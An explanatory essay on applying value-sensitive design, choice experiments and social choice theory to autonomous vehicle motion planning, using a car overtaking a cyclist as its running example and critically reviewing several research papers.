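Risk formulas count injuries, but a cyclist may also mind being frightened, splashed or followed closely for several minutes. Before a planner can account for these concerns, engineers have to identify them and express them as something the car can measure. Value-sensitive design is a method for doing both. Batya Friedman and her colleagues developed it for information technology, where disputes were often about privacy, and vehicle engineers later adapted it.

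### Three kinds of investigation

*Value Sensitive Design in the Development of Driverless Vehicles* (Graubohm, Schräder and Maurer, 2020) uses Friedman's broad definition of a value as something that "a person or group consider important in life". Punctuality and comfort therefore count as values, along with safety and fairness. Designers carry out three kinds of investigation and repeat them as the design develops.

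In conceptual investigations, designers list everyone the system will affect, work out what each of them values, and look for conflicts. Direct stakeholders use or operate the system, while indirect stakeholders are affected by it without using it. For the car behind the cyclist, the passenger is a direct stakeholder, and the cyclist and the road authority are indirect ones. Ordinary market research would probably miss the cyclist because she isn't a customer.

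Empirical investigations use interviews, surveys and observation to find out whether people hold the values designers attributed to them, and which values they put first when two conflict. Technical investigations examine how a particular mechanism helps or harms each value. A camera inside the car, for example, makes it easier to look after a child travelling alone but reduces every passenger's privacy.

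Graubohm and colleagues fit these steps into the normal development of a vehicle. The team does conceptual and empirical work before deciding what the vehicle should do, technical work while designing the system, and a second round of empirical work to test the prototypes. If no available technology can serve the stakeholders' values, the team changes the planned functions.

An inspector can't check a car for privacy in general, so values like this must eventually become requirements that somebody can test. In one example, a team decides not to store passengers' health data because of privacy concerns, and the requirement becomes "the system shall delete health data of passengers after their ride is completed". An inspector can test this by checking the car's memory after a ride.

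### From respect for cyclists to a passing distance

The philosopher Ibo van de Poel describes a chain from values to norms to design requirements, in which each step exists for the sake of the one before. If the value is respect for cyclists, a matching norm is that an overtaking vehicle should neither endanger nor frighten a cyclist. The requirement might then be that the car leaves at least 1.5 metres between its widest point and the cyclist, which is about the distance many traffic codes use.

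Suppose the lane is 3.25 metres wide, the cyclist's outer handlebar is 1.05 metres from the kerb, and the car measures 2 metres across its mirrors. With a gap of 1.5 metres, the far side of the car is 4.55 metres from the kerb, so it crosses the centre line by 1.3 metres. If the errors in the car's estimate of the gap follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, the planner must aim for 1.7 metres to be about 98% sure of leaving 1.5, which puts the car 1.5 metres over the line. On this road, the requirement rules out Close and leaves only Follow and Wide. The engineers chose the required gap for the cyclist's sake, but it conflicts with the road authority's wish for cars to keep to their lanes.

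The requirement also captures only part of the norm. A car that never overtakes satisfies it, but the cyclist in the running example would rather be overtaken with plenty of room than followed. The team would need a second requirement, perhaps a minimum following distance or a limit on how long the car stays behind her. Interviews might also show that the gap isn't the main problem. *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (Rakow, Collenette et al., 2025) mentions splashing water, noise and obstruction as things a team might discover by showing cyclists different versions of a close pass. If splashing is the problem, the car should slow down on a wet road even when it leaves 1.5 metres. An engineer who doesn't know why the 1.5 metres was chosen probably can't see the need for this.

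Engineers still have to decide whether to make the requirement a hard constraint or a cost that the planner can trade against time. In *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations*, Thornton (2018) pairs constraints with moral theories based on duties, and costs with those based on consequences. She used virtue ethics, which starts from good character, to help choose the relative weights on following the path, avoiding obstacles and obeying traffic law. She then tested the resulting steering controllers in a real vehicle on a two-lane road with an obstruction and a double yellow line.

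### A hidden crosswalk and a family car

The first well-known planner designed this way dealt with a pedestrian crosswalk partly hidden from the car's sensors. In *Value Sensitive Design for Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning*, Thornton, Lewis and colleagues (2018) started from the values of safety, legality and mobility. They modelled the car's approach to the crosswalk as a partially observable Markov decision process, which represents a series of decisions made without full knowledge of the situation. Whether someone is crossing is never certain, so the software maintains a probability, called a belief, and updates it with each new measurement.

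A simplified version of the update shows why hidden areas matter. Let $b$ be the belief that someone is about to cross, $d$ the chance that the sensors detect such a person, and $f$ the chance of a false alarm. If the sensors report nothing, the new belief is

$$b'=\frac{b(1-d)}{b(1-d)+(1-b)(1-f)}.$$

Suppose $b$ is 10% and $f$ is 5%. With a clear view and a $d$ of 80%, an empty reading lowers the belief to 2.3%. If a parked van reduces $d$ to 20%, the same reading lowers it only to 8.6%. This fits the principle behind *Autonomous Vehicle Speed Control for Safe Navigation of Occluded Pedestrian Crosswalk* (Thornton, 2018) that the car's speed should depend on how uncertain the software is about the road ahead.

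The team used dynamic programming, which works backwards from possible outcomes, to calculate the best acceleration for each belief. They tested the controller in real time on an experimental vehicle on a closed course, and Thornton's thesis reports a second round of design and testing. Closed-course tests can show whether the controller works, but not whether people who use a crosswalk every day find its driving acceptable. Engineers can use the three values to choose the terms in the model's reward function, but they need some other basis for weighting them.

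Graubohm and colleagues applied the method to tasks other than driving. Their vehicle, autoELF, planned within a German research project, was a driverless family car meant to carry children and elderly people travelling alone. It therefore had to take over jobs that drivers do besides driving, such as making sure a child gets out safely. The team listed ten groups of stakeholders, from users and control-room operators to politicians, and recorded which values each planned function would serve or harm.

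| Planned function | Helps | Harms |
|---|---|---|
| Let people in and out only at suitable places | Safety, accessibility | Mobility, freedom, efficiency |
| Limit what certain passengers, such as children, can do | Safety, trust | Mobility, freedom, privacy |
| Film the interior | Safety, transparency | Freedom, trust, privacy |

The list of values revealed conflicts that an analysis of passengers' needs alone had missed. If a child can't change the car's destination, for instance, parents get most of the benefit in safety and trust, while the child loses freedom. But the design team made the lists itself and had only planned to interview stakeholders and test a prototype, so the table shows what the engineers expected parents and children to value.

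### Designing around conflicts

Rakow and colleagues think that value-sensitive design recognises tensions between values but lacks a formal way to analyse conflicts that develop as people act, so they borrow one from game theory. Their model gives each road user goals, beliefs and possible actions. A conflict exists when, given what a road user believes, no option is clearly better than the others at meeting that person's goals. These beliefs can be wrong, as when two drivers each think the other refuses to yield but there is room for both. A car may also pass a cyclist legally and upset her without its software detecting a conflict.

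In this procedure, developers start with cautious guesses about what stakeholders value. They build a simple model of a typical encounter, such as an overtake, and have a computer search it for situations in which the goals conflict. They show these situations to stakeholders, for example as animations, then correct the model and the assumed values and search again. To study a car passing close to a cyclist, they would start with a simulated car that gives little weight to the cyclist's comfort, so that the search finds many legal manoeuvres for cyclists to comment on.

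Once developers have found a conflict, they can change the car's beliefs, its available actions or its goals. In the overtaking example, they could add sensing that recognises signs of discomfort, disable close overtakes, or give travel time less priority. Rakow and colleagues say that any one of these changes can dissolve the conflict, but that seems too generous. Better sensing lets the car detect the cyclist's discomfort, but the car still has to respond to it. Disabling close overtakes or giving travel time less priority settles the conflict in the cyclist's favour, which may well be right, but the passenger still loses time.

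They also propose limits on which conflicts the car may settle alone. An operational design domain is the set of conditions, such as road type and weather, in which a vehicle may drive itself. Their "value-aligned" version adds a partial ranking of goals and a rule for when the car must hand a decision to someone else. In their example, a car on a motorway may choose freely between three unranked goals: lower emissions, a shorter trip and smoother traffic. The driver has accepted a trip up to 20% longer, and the software asks the driver if it is 85% confident that the trip will exceed this limit. AIhub's *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (2025), a summary for general readers, adds that the ranking can depend on the trip. Punctuality might outrank saving fuel on the way to an important meeting, but not on a leisure trip.

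The same 20% limit can apply to the cyclist. Suppose the car would normally drive at 40 km/h and she rides at 20. Each kilometre behind her adds a minute and a half to the trip, so on a 20-minute trip the car could follow for about 2.7 kilometres before reaching the limit. It would then ask the passenger what to do, which gives the decision to the person who gains most from overtaking and gives the cyclist no say. A handover rule therefore has to specify which stakeholder decides, and that is itself a value choice.

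Rakow and colleagues haven't tested the method on a vehicle or in simulation. They also leave open how often a car may disregard a value before it counts as misaligned. They suggest, as one option, requiring that environmental concerns outrank efficiency for more than half the distance driven. A quota like this may suit fuel consumption, where savings on one road make up for waste on another, but it would protect cyclists poorly, because overtaking some cyclists considerately doesn't make up for frightening another.

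### Eighteen experts and a double yellow line

For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) conducted the kind of interviews that the family-car team had only planned, although with experts on automated vehicles. They contacted 35 experts and interviewed 18, 12 from academia and six from industry. The group included specialists in motion planning, ethics, psychology and law, mostly from the Netherlands, the United States and the United Kingdom.

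The experts first answered open questions about what an automated vehicle should consider when it plans a manoeuvre. Suryana and colleagues sorted the experts' reasons into 13 categories, including safety, legal compliance, efficiency, comfort, fairness, environmental responsibility and adaptation to local customs. The experts then watched a video of a car coming up behind a cyclist riding at half its speed. The car's passenger has an important meeting. The opposite lane is empty for the moment, but a double yellow line forbids crossing into it, and no safe passing zone is in sight.

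Only one expert, the only specialist in the law on automated vehicles, said the car should stay behind the cyclist. Several others said it should overtake despite the line. They argued that a long queue creates its own dangers, that the cyclist may find it stressful to have a car behind her, and that people won't accept cars that drive so timidly. Some of the disagreement came from different readings of the same value. One expert cited safety as a reason to follow, because overtaking is risky, while another cited it as a reason to overtake, because holding up traffic is risky too. The experts also disagreed about how strictly cars should obey the law. Some treated obedience to traffic rules as a moral minimum, while another thought a car should sometimes depart from the posted speed limit to match the surrounding traffic.

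Suryana and colleagues draw three guidelines from the interviews:

- Safety always comes first.
- If strict obedience to the law gets in the way of legitimate values such as comfort or efficiency, the car should do the practical thing, provided that it fully maintains safety.
- Obeying the law is the default, but the car may depart from it within tight limits when a more important value requires this.

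Engineers would still need to turn these norms into requirements for a planner. Overtaking across the centre line always carries some risk, so a car that followed the second guideline literally and "fully" maintained safety would never do it. If engineers allow a small risk, they need a threshold, as with ranked rules, and the interviews don't supply one.

The evidence for the guidelines is also weaker than the near-unanimity suggests. The main question was what the car would do, and only some experts volunteered an opinion on what it should do. Several predicted that a human driver would take over and overtake, which can't happen in a car without a driver. The paper describes one expert inconsistently, as both a defender of strict rule-following and someone who favours overtaking. Later in the interview, the experts ranked three manoeuvres very similar to Follow, Close and Wide, and ranked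 the importance of the passenger's, cyclist's and policymaker's intentions. Those answers would be more useful for setting priorities, but the paper leaves them for future work. Nobody took part specifically as a cyclist, so the evidence about what stresses cyclists comes from experts' impressions.

### How long should the car take to make sure?

Some value choices are so deep in the software that stakeholders would never think to ask about them. In *Fast or Accurate?*, Cooper and Levy (2022) discuss the trade-off between speed and accuracy, which exists in any system of connected computers. A car's cameras, radar and other sensors sometimes produce conflicting pictures of the road. Reconciling them takes time, so engineers have to decide how much certainty to require before the car acts. A cash machine can take several seconds to check an account balance, and a social network can briefly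 show comments in the wrong order, but a car can't tolerate much delay or error.

Spending half a second comparing sensors would turn a safe stop into a collision, just as the extra half-second did in the earlier example of late detection. But a quicker check will mistake more shadows for people, and each time the car will brake hard needlessly, endangering people in it and in the car behind. The time limit on this check therefore affects how risk is divided between pedestrians and people in cars, although it looks like a matter of computer performance.

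Cooper and Levy compare the trade-off between accuracy and speed to a movable dial, because the best setting depends on the surroundings. On an empty country road, a car that detects someone far ahead can take time to make sure. In a busy city, an extra half-second could be catastrophic. They add that this technical trade-off doesn't correspond neatly to the social one between safety and efficiency. The car can also gain time for a more accurate decision by driving more slowly, but this makes the passenger's trip longer.

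Cooper and Levy's main example is the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian. The software received conflicting information about her for more than six seconds and didn't resolve it in time to brake. They acknowledge that several errors coincided and that the human backup driver wasn't paying attention. The crash also had less to do with a poor balance between deciding quickly and deciding accurately than they suggest. Six seconds is far too long under any reasonable balance, and the larger fault was that the software had no sensible way to act while the information conflicted. Slowing down would probably have been safe, since there were no other cars on the road.

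Their argument for public debate doesn't depend on that case. When manufacturers treat such settings as technical details, they make decisions about other people's safety that regulators and the public can't see. Cooper and Levy want computer scientists to build tools that show regulators how a car makes this trade-off, before it goes on sale and after a crash. Few people could say whether a tenth of a second is the right time limit, but many more could discuss how many needless emergency stops they would accept to prevent one injury to a pedestrian. Engineers could then use the answer to set the limit.

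### What the method leaves undecided

Value-sensitive design has no rule for settling the conflicts it reveals. Its defenders can reply that a better design sometimes makes a rule unnecessary. Graubohm and colleagues suggest leaving health monitoring off until a passenger agrees to it, and letting each family decide how closely to supervise its own rides. This works because different families can have different settings. But when a car overtakes a cyclist, it leaves a single gap that affects both the cyclist and the passenger. Researchers can ask the public how to trade delay against risk, through choice experiments for instance, but they would then be relying on survey evidence to settle the conflict.

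The designers also decide who counts as a stakeholder. The family-car team listed other road users as stakeholders but left them out of its table of values because it thought they mattered mainly to the driving function, which also covered choosing where to stop and when to open the doors. This division of labour is reasonable if the driving team makes its own list and includes the cyclist who might ride into an opening door. If each team assumes the other has considered her, her values will be left out. Searching a model for conflicts doesn't solve this, because the search can only find conflicts between people the developers included.

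As a partial remedy, Rakow and colleagues suggest continuing to collect complaints after the cars are in service. A cyclist can report a frightening overtake whether or not anyone listed her as a stakeholder, and engineers can compare her report with the car's records. If the car recorded only distance and speed, they may find nothing wrong, so they might add road conditions or splashing to what it records. But she has to know where to complain, and the company still decides which complaints lead to changes.

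Complaints can also show that values have changed since the design was finished. Rakow and colleagues suggest that engineers could respond by adjusting the conditions under which the car decides for itself, but they consider it an open question how best to update a car already in service. A change in complaints is hard to interpret. If reports of close passes fall by half within a year, cyclists may have come to trust the cars, or they may have stopped riding on those roads.

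## Can public preferences supply the weights?

When value-sensitive design leaves a conflict between values unsettled, researchers can ask people to make many such trade-offs and calculate the weights that best explain their answers. The weights would then come from the public rather than from engineers adjusting them until the car seemed to drive well.

### The Moral Machine

The best-known attempt to collect such answers is the Moral Machine, a website that opened in June 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza et al., 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions by visitors from 233 countries and territories. Visitors decide whether a car with failed brakes should stay on course and kill one group of characters or swerve and kill another. Each group has up to five members, who may include children, executives, homeless people and pets. The scenarios vary nine factors: species, number,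 age, sex, fitness, social status, whether the characters are passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians are crossing legally, and whether the car has to swerve.

Awad and colleagues measured each factor by how much it changed a character's chance of being spared, averaged over all the other factors. The difference for age was 0.49, so visitors saved the young group about three times in four when it faced an old one. The three strongest preferences were for humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Preferences for pedestrians over passengers and for staying on course were weak. Almost half a million visitors also reported their age, sex, education, income, politics and religion, and none of these characteristics reversed any preference.

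Answers differed more between countries. Awad and colleagues grouped 130 countries into three clusters according to how similar their answers were. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the "Eastern" cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, than in the "Southern" cluster, which consists of Latin America and some places with French influence. The Southern cluster also had a stronger preference for sparing women and a weaker one for sparing humans over pets. People in poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who cross illegally. A manufacturer that took its weights from the survey would therefore have to decide whether to use different weights in different countries.

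Visitors to the Moral Machine chose to take part, so they don't represent their countries, and Awad and colleagues hope that governments will organise more inclusive consultations. Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues (2025), in *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles*, object that the survey doesn't show why people chose as they did. People may spare children because children are more vulnerable, are less able to get out of the way, or have had less of their lives. The first reason would also apply to a frail 85-year-old, but the last would not. Visitors also couldn't add a factor that the designers had missed, or choose a third option. Tolmeijer and colleagues mention another survey in which people wanted the car to stay in its lane and make an emergency stop, whether or not this did the most good overall. Visitors to the Moral Machine couldn't choose this because the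 brakes have failed in its scenarios.

The results are also little help with ordinary driving, because the scenarios, like other trolley cases, leave out delay, discomfort and small risks.

### How choices yield weights

A discrete choice experiment can cover such things. Participants choose between options that differ on a few attributes, and researchers infer from the choices how much each attribute matters. The most common way to do this is the multinomial logit model, which gives option $j$ a utility $V_j$ and a probability of being chosen:

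$$V_j=\sum_k\beta_k x_{jk},\qquad P(j)=\frac{e^{V_j}}{\sum_m e^{V_m}}$$

Here $x_{jk}$ is the level of attribute $k$ in option $j$, and $\beta_k$ is its weight. With two options, the predicted choice depends only on the difference in utility. At a difference of 0, people are equally likely to choose either option. At 1, 73% choose the option with higher utility, and at 2, 88% do. Software then searches for the weights that make the participants' actual choices most probable.

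Suppose people choose between trips that differ in delay and in the risk of serious injury, and a model fitted to their choices gives weights of −0.2 per minute and −0.5 per one-in-a-million risk. (These numbers are invented.) The average participant would then accept a 2.5-minute delay to avoid a one-in-a-million risk. A planner needs this ratio. The weights mean less by themselves because their size also depends on how predictable people's choices are. If the participants had answered more carelessly, both weights would have been closer to zero, even with the same priorities. Weights from two separately fitted models are therefore not directly comparable.

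Each level of an attribute can also have its own weight, so the penalty for risk doesn't have to rise in a straight line. In the cyclist example, suppose people attach penalties of 0, 1 and 4 to risk scores of 0, 6 and 10, and penalties of 0, 1 and 3 to the same scores for delay. Follow then has a total penalty of 3, Close has 4 and Wide has 2. A well-designed choice experiment could therefore supply weights that select Wide, the compromise, which fixed linear weights on the same scores never do.

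The basic model uses one set of weights for everyone and treats disagreement as noise. If half the participants cared only about delay and the other half only about risk, the model would describe a typical person who cares moderately about both, although no participant did. More complex versions let the weights vary between people, but they need more data.

### An ethical goal function from 89 people

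Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025), in *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*, used this method to build a formula that would let a car compare actions by the public's moral preferences. They recruited 89 people on a Dutch university campus and excluded two who failed the attention checks. Most participants were students, and 80% were between 18 and 24. Bicycles were the main form of transport for 36% and cars for 8%. Gros and colleagues present the study as a proof of concept and don't claim that the formula's weights are right for public roads.

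The options differed on six attributes, each with four levels.

| Attribute | Lowest level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | None | Death |
| Psychological damage | None | Severe trauma |
| Victim's moral responsibility | Fully responsible, such as running into the road | Victim of external factors, such as being pushed |
| Fair innings | Victim over 80 | Victim is a child |
| Legality of the car's action | Fully legal | Severe violation, such as running a red light |
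| Environmental harm | Minimal | Large-scale destruction |

"Fair innings" is the idea that everyone should get a chance at a full life, so harm to someone young is worse. Each participant made 24 choices from a set of 30, and could decline to choose.

In one choice, both options cause a minor injury and a little distress. In the first option, the car commits a minor infraction, does heavy environmental damage and injures an old person who is a victim of circumstances. In the second, it commits a severe violation, does minimal environmental damage and injures a younger adult who wasn't at fault. The published weights for the attributes that differ add up to −2.97 for the first option and −2.68 for the second, so the model predicts that about 57% of people would choose the second.

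The function ranks outcomes by harm before it applies these weights. It sorts them into a low-harm group (no injury or a minor one) and a high-harm group (severe injury or death), and always chooses an option in the low-harm group over one in the high-harm group. Only when both options are in the same group does it add up weighted attributes, using one set of weights for "critical" cases, in which the harm is severe, and another for the rest.

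The main experiment provides no evidence for that first rule, because participants never chose between an option in one group and an option in the other. Gros and colleagues built the rule in after a pilot with ten people, in which physical harm dominated everything else. The rule is plausible if the outcomes are certain. But on the road it needs a threshold for how likely severe harm must be before a trajectory belongs in the high-harm group, and the participants' answers don't supply one.

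### How good is 63.8%?

Gros and colleagues tested their model five times, holding back a different fifth of the choices each time. It predicted an average of 63.8% of the held-back choices correctly, ranging from 57.5% to 66.6%. They compare this with 50% for random guessing.

A better baseline is how much the participants agreed with one another, because a model that makes the same prediction for everyone can't beat the most popular answer to each scenario. Gros and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.29, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If the participants chose the two options about equally often overall, two people facing the same scenario agreed roughly 65% of the time. Always predicting the most popular answer would then be right roughly 65% to 77% of the time, depending on how evenly disagreement was spread over the scenarios. The 30 most popular answers,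 one for each scenario, would therefore probably have predicted these participants' choices at least as well as the weights did.

The test didn't check whether the formula can handle scenarios that aren't on the list, although that would be the obvious reason to use a formula. The five parts contained 417 or 418 choices each, which suggests that the researchers divided up individual choices at random. In that case, the model's training data included other people's answers to the test scenarios. Holding back entire scenarios would have been a harder and more useful test.

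Another measure of fit also makes the model look better than it is. Its rho-squared is 0.43 for critical cases and 0.46 for the others, which Gros and colleagues call strong. Rho-squared here measures the improvement over a model that assigns equal probability to the two options and "no choice". Participants declined to choose only 3.4% of the time, and a model based on that rate alone, with no information about ethics, would already score about 0.25.

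Participants may have answered carefully and still disagreed. Gros and colleagues think the low agreement reflects real moral differences, and they point out that democracies work despite such differences. This is reasonable, but these differences make the average a poor description of what "society" prefers. They suggest estimating separate goal functions for groups of like-minded people. Somebody would then have to choose between the functions or combine them, perhaps by simulating a vote with models of individual people. Social choice theory studies this kind of problem.

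### What the coefficients can mean

The published weights for critical cases include these:

| Level | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Severe injury | +0.455 |
| Death | −0.697 |
| Moderate distress | −0.992 |
| Severe trauma | −1.539 |
| Fully legal action | 0 |
| Minor infraction | −1.71 |
| Moderate infraction | −1.24 |
| Severe violation | −1.87 |

Every option in the critical scenarios had one of two levels of physical harm, severe injury or death, so adding the same number to both coefficients would not change which option the model ranks higher. Only the difference between the two coefficients, about 1.15, is informative. The positive coefficient for severe injury therefore doesn't show that participants liked severe injuries, and the coefficients for trauma and death don't show that they thought trauma more than twice as bad as death.

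These scenarios also limited psychological damage to two levels, moderate distress and severe trauma, because people in the pilot had found it unrealistic for someone to be killed or badly hurt without much distress. The gap between these two levels is 0.55, about half the gap between severe injury and death, which is much more believable.

Even the differences between the coefficients can't all be right. Suppose a car can either kill someone while obeying every rule, or briefly enter a bus lane and cause a severe injury. The first option scores −0.70 and the second scores 0.455 − 1.71, or about −1.26, so a car following the function would choose the death. The participants are unlikely to have wanted this. When asked directly, all of them said that physical harm should always count, while only 13% said so of legality and 21% thought that legality should never count. The coefficients also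 make a minor infraction worse than a moderate one, such as speeding by 10 to 20 km/h in a residential area.

The small number of scenarios is a likely cause. The 12 critical scenarios gave only 12 comparisons between actions, from which the software had to estimate 23 parameters. The only other data came from the rare refusals to choose. When two levels tend to occur together, such as a legal action and an elderly victim, the software can't separate their effects, and the estimates become strongly correlated. Gros and colleagues found 13 pairs with a correlation above 0.8 in the critical model and 30 in the other. They take some of these correlations as signs that people link the moral concerns involved, but acknowledge that the design of the scenarios may explain at least one. The design seems the better explanation for most of them.

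Gros and colleagues dealt with the worst cases by dropping or merging parameters until each model had about 14. The 63.8% accuracy seems to apply to these simplified models, but the published tables give the weights from before the simplification. An engineer who copied the tables into a planner would therefore be using weights that nobody had tested in this way.

They also conclude that responsibility matters more when lives are at stake, because the penalty for harming someone who wasn't responsible is −1.89 in critical cases and −0.72 in the others. They may be right, but the two models were fitted separately, so the penalty could also be larger in critical cases because people answered those questions more predictably.

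If nobody gets hurt in the cyclist example and the close pass causes the cyclist "low distress", the non-critical weights give Follow a score of 0.04 and Close a score of −0.17 on the attributes that differ. Wide scores −0.97 because driving on the wrong side of the road to avoid an obstacle counts as a severe violation. The function ranks the options in the same order as the road authority, so the car stays behind the bicycle indefinitely. The passenger's wait doesn't affect the scores because delay is not one of the six attributes. Gros and colleagues had considered delay but kept only the five attributes that earlier participants found most relevant, plus environmental harm.

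### Augmented Utilitarianism

The theory behind the goal function comes from research on the safety of advanced AI. *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* (Aliman and Kester, 2019) addresses "perverse instantiation", in which a machine achieves a goal in a way that nobody intended. For example, a machine told to make everyone happy might kill everyone, because no unhappy people would then be left. The paper attributes such failures partly to utility functions that score only the final outcome and leave out how people today feel about the way the machine reaches it.

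Augmented Utilitarianism therefore assigns utility to the whole change, from the starting situation through the action to the outcome. This utility also depends on the mental state of the people judging the change, whom Aliman and Kester call experiencers. The utility of an outcome, $u(s')$, becomes $u_e(s,a,s')$, where $s$ is the starting situation, $a$ the action, $s'$ the outcome and $e$ the experiencer. Two overtakes that leave a cyclist equally unhurt can then have different utilities if one frightened her or broke the law. Aliman and Kester think this combines the focus on the agent in virtue ethics, on the action in duty-based ethics and on the outcome in consequentialism.

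The wider scope of utility changes little for a planner, because von Neumann and Morgenstern's argument already allows an outcome to include how it came about. The experiencer is the more distinctive idea. In the earlier study by Gros and colleagues, experiencers are people whom a moral authority, typically a legislature or other governing body, appoints to represent society. In practice, 100 people recruited on a campus filled this role and rated how relevant each attribute was to a set of traffic scenarios.

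Aliman and Kester call their theory non-normative. It is meant to identify what a society should want a machine to do if the society wants to maximise utility as the society defines it. But somebody has to decide who the experiencers are and how far their reactions should determine what the machine does, and both are moral decisions.

The theory also includes a safeguard that the choice experiment lacked. People are bad at predicting how they will feel about a future situation, so Aliman and Kester propose letting them experience it in virtual reality before they judge it. Gros and colleagues used written descriptions because six attributes are hard to show at once. Some participants said they would have been more confident if they could have seen the situation. Gros and colleagues next plan to show people the function's decisions in simulations, along with the reasons for them, and then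 keep revising the function.

### A reward learned from two raters

Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *The Ethical Decision Head*, replaced the weighted sum with a neural network. Their software takes over when braking can no longer prevent a collision, and it either stays on course or swerves left or right. Human raters looked at pairs of trajectories and picked the more ethical one. The network learned to give each trajectory a score $R$ such that the probability of a rater preferring A to B is

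$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(A)-R(B))}}.$$

This is the logit model for two options, except that the score doesn't have to be a sum of separate attributes. A second network then learned to drive by trial and error. In its reward, the learned score had a weight of 0.7 and a fixed set of safety rules had a weight of 0.3.

The study had only two raters, both from a college population and without formal training in ethics. It used 200 scenarios, 40 of them for testing. Mbrice and colleagues compared the agent's choices with a utilitarian answer key, which picks the action that injures the fewest pedestrians. The agent matched the key in 42.5% of the test scenarios. An agent trained without the human ratings, on a reward the designers wrote, peaked at 90.3%.

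In Mbrice and colleagues' account, the agent scored low because it had learned the raters' values well, and those values weren't utilitarian. They report that the raters favoured self-sacrifice or inaction over actively redirecting harm, even when redirecting it would have reduced casualties, and that the agent learned to do the same. In about half the scenarios, it chose self-sacrifice over the action with the fewest casualties. They link this pattern to omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by action more harshly than harm caused by inaction.

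The paper's own results suggest that the agent simply learned poorly. It never swerved left, although swerving left matches the answer key in half of the 200 scenarios. A program that always swerved left would have scored about 50%, which is better than the trained agent. Omission bias should discourage swerving in either direction, yet the agent did swerve right. The reward network also overfitted, so the agent's results by the utilitarian measure kept falling while the learned score levelled off. And since the answer key counts only pedestrians, a tendency to sacrifice the passenger to spare pedestrians should have raised the agent's score.

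The two accuracy figures aren't quite comparable either. 17 correct out of 40 gives 42.5%, but no whole number out of 40 gives 90.3%, so that figure must come from a different test or an average. Disagreeing with a utilitarian answer key is also a failure only if the car was supposed to be utilitarian. Mbrice and colleagues acknowledge that with two raters they can't separate personal quirks from common human tendencies. They could test whether a network can learn people's ethics from ratings by measuring how well it predicts the judgements of people whose ratings it hasn't seen.

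### Is a preference a reason?

*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2019) argues that surveys can't establish what a car ought to do. Even if most people prefer to spare the young, concluding from this alone that cars should do so commits the naturalistic fallacy of deriving an "ought" from an "is". Adding the premise that machines should follow observed preferences would make the argument valid, but the paper rejects that premise because people often behave badly, and whole societies have condoned slavery.

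They apply this to the Moral Machine. If a population placed less value on the lives of an ethnic minority, cars programmed with its preferences would give those lives less weight. The survey's designers avoided the problem by leaving race out, but that was an ethical choice, and it made the survey a less accurate picture of the culture. The designers did include social status, and visitors tended to spare executives over homeless people.

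People's preferences can also conflict with their own principles. In the choice experiment by Gros and colleagues, many participants were uneasy about judging people by age, but the victim's age still influenced their choices. Those choices may show what they really care about, or their discomfort may show that they would reject the choices after more thought. More data of the same type wouldn't settle whether a car should follow people's choices or their principles.

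Awad and colleagues defend the use of public preferences on practical grounds. Even if ethicists agreed on how cars should behave, their work would be useless if citizens disliked the answer enough to refuse to buy the cars or tolerate them on the road. Awad and colleagues don't think public opinion alone should decide policy. A government might well refuse to give children special protection, for instance, but it should be ready to explain its decision and face a backlash when a car kills a child. Public preferences therefore help predict opposition to a policy, but they don't show whether the policy is right.

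There is a better argument for using preferences in ordinary driving. People who bear a risk have a claim to some say in how it is shared, and many of the weights have no correct value that an expert could discover. No ethical principle determines how many seconds a passenger should wait to give a cyclist another 20 centimetres. In Kim and colleagues' view, principles set the conditions an action must meet, and observing people's values and beliefs shows whether it meets them. If the principle is that a car shouldn't frighten anyone for a trivial gain, engineers still have to find out which overtakes frighten cyclists and how much passengers mind waiting. *Goodness behind a wheel* (2026), a study of moral judgement in simulated traffic, mentions related "hybrid" proposals that combine laypeople's intuitions with experts' judgement.

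The philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished people's preferences about their own lives from their preferences about how others should fare. A cyclist's wish for more room is evidence about her interests, but a survey visitor's wish to save the executive is not evidence about anyone's interests, and counting it lets prejudice influence the weights. The Moral Machine mostly measures preferences of the second type, as do several attributes in the goal function, such as fair innings. Asking cyclists and passengers how they would trade room against delay would probably be more useful to a planner.

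The answers would still depend on whom the researchers asked. Suppose cyclists say that a car should wait up to 30 seconds to leave them half a metre more space, and people who travel by car say five seconds. With equal numbers of each, the average is 17.5 seconds. With the proportions on the Dutch campus, where 36% mainly cycled and 8% mainly used a car, the average for those two groups would be about 25 seconds.

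## What does social choice theory prove about combining values?

Averaging survey answers requires people to give numbers, such as how many seconds a car should wait, while voting only requires them to say which option they prefer. Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. Some of its best-known results prove that no method can have all the properties people would want.

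### A vote on the overtake

In the running example, the cyclist ranks Wide first, then Follow, then Close. The passenger's order is Close, Wide, Follow, and the road authority's is Follow, Close, Wide. Suppose they vote on two options at a time.

| Vote | For the first option | For the second option | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide or Follow | Cyclist, passenger | Road authority | Wide |
| Follow or Close | Cyclist, road authority | Passenger | Follow |
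| Close or Wide | Passenger, road authority | Cyclist | Close |

Every option loses to another by two votes to one. Each stakeholder has a consistent ranking, but the majority's preferences form a loop, called a Condorcet cycle after the eighteenth-century French mathematician who discovered it. If three people ranked three options at random, only 12 of the 216 possible combinations would produce a cycle, but cycles would be more common for a planner with many candidate trajectories.

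A planner that compared trajectories in pairs and kept each winner would end up with whichever one it considered last. If it starts with Wide and Follow, Wide wins and then loses to Close. If it starts with Follow and Close, Follow wins and then loses to Wide. The room the cyclist gets would therefore depend on the order in which the software generates the trajectories.

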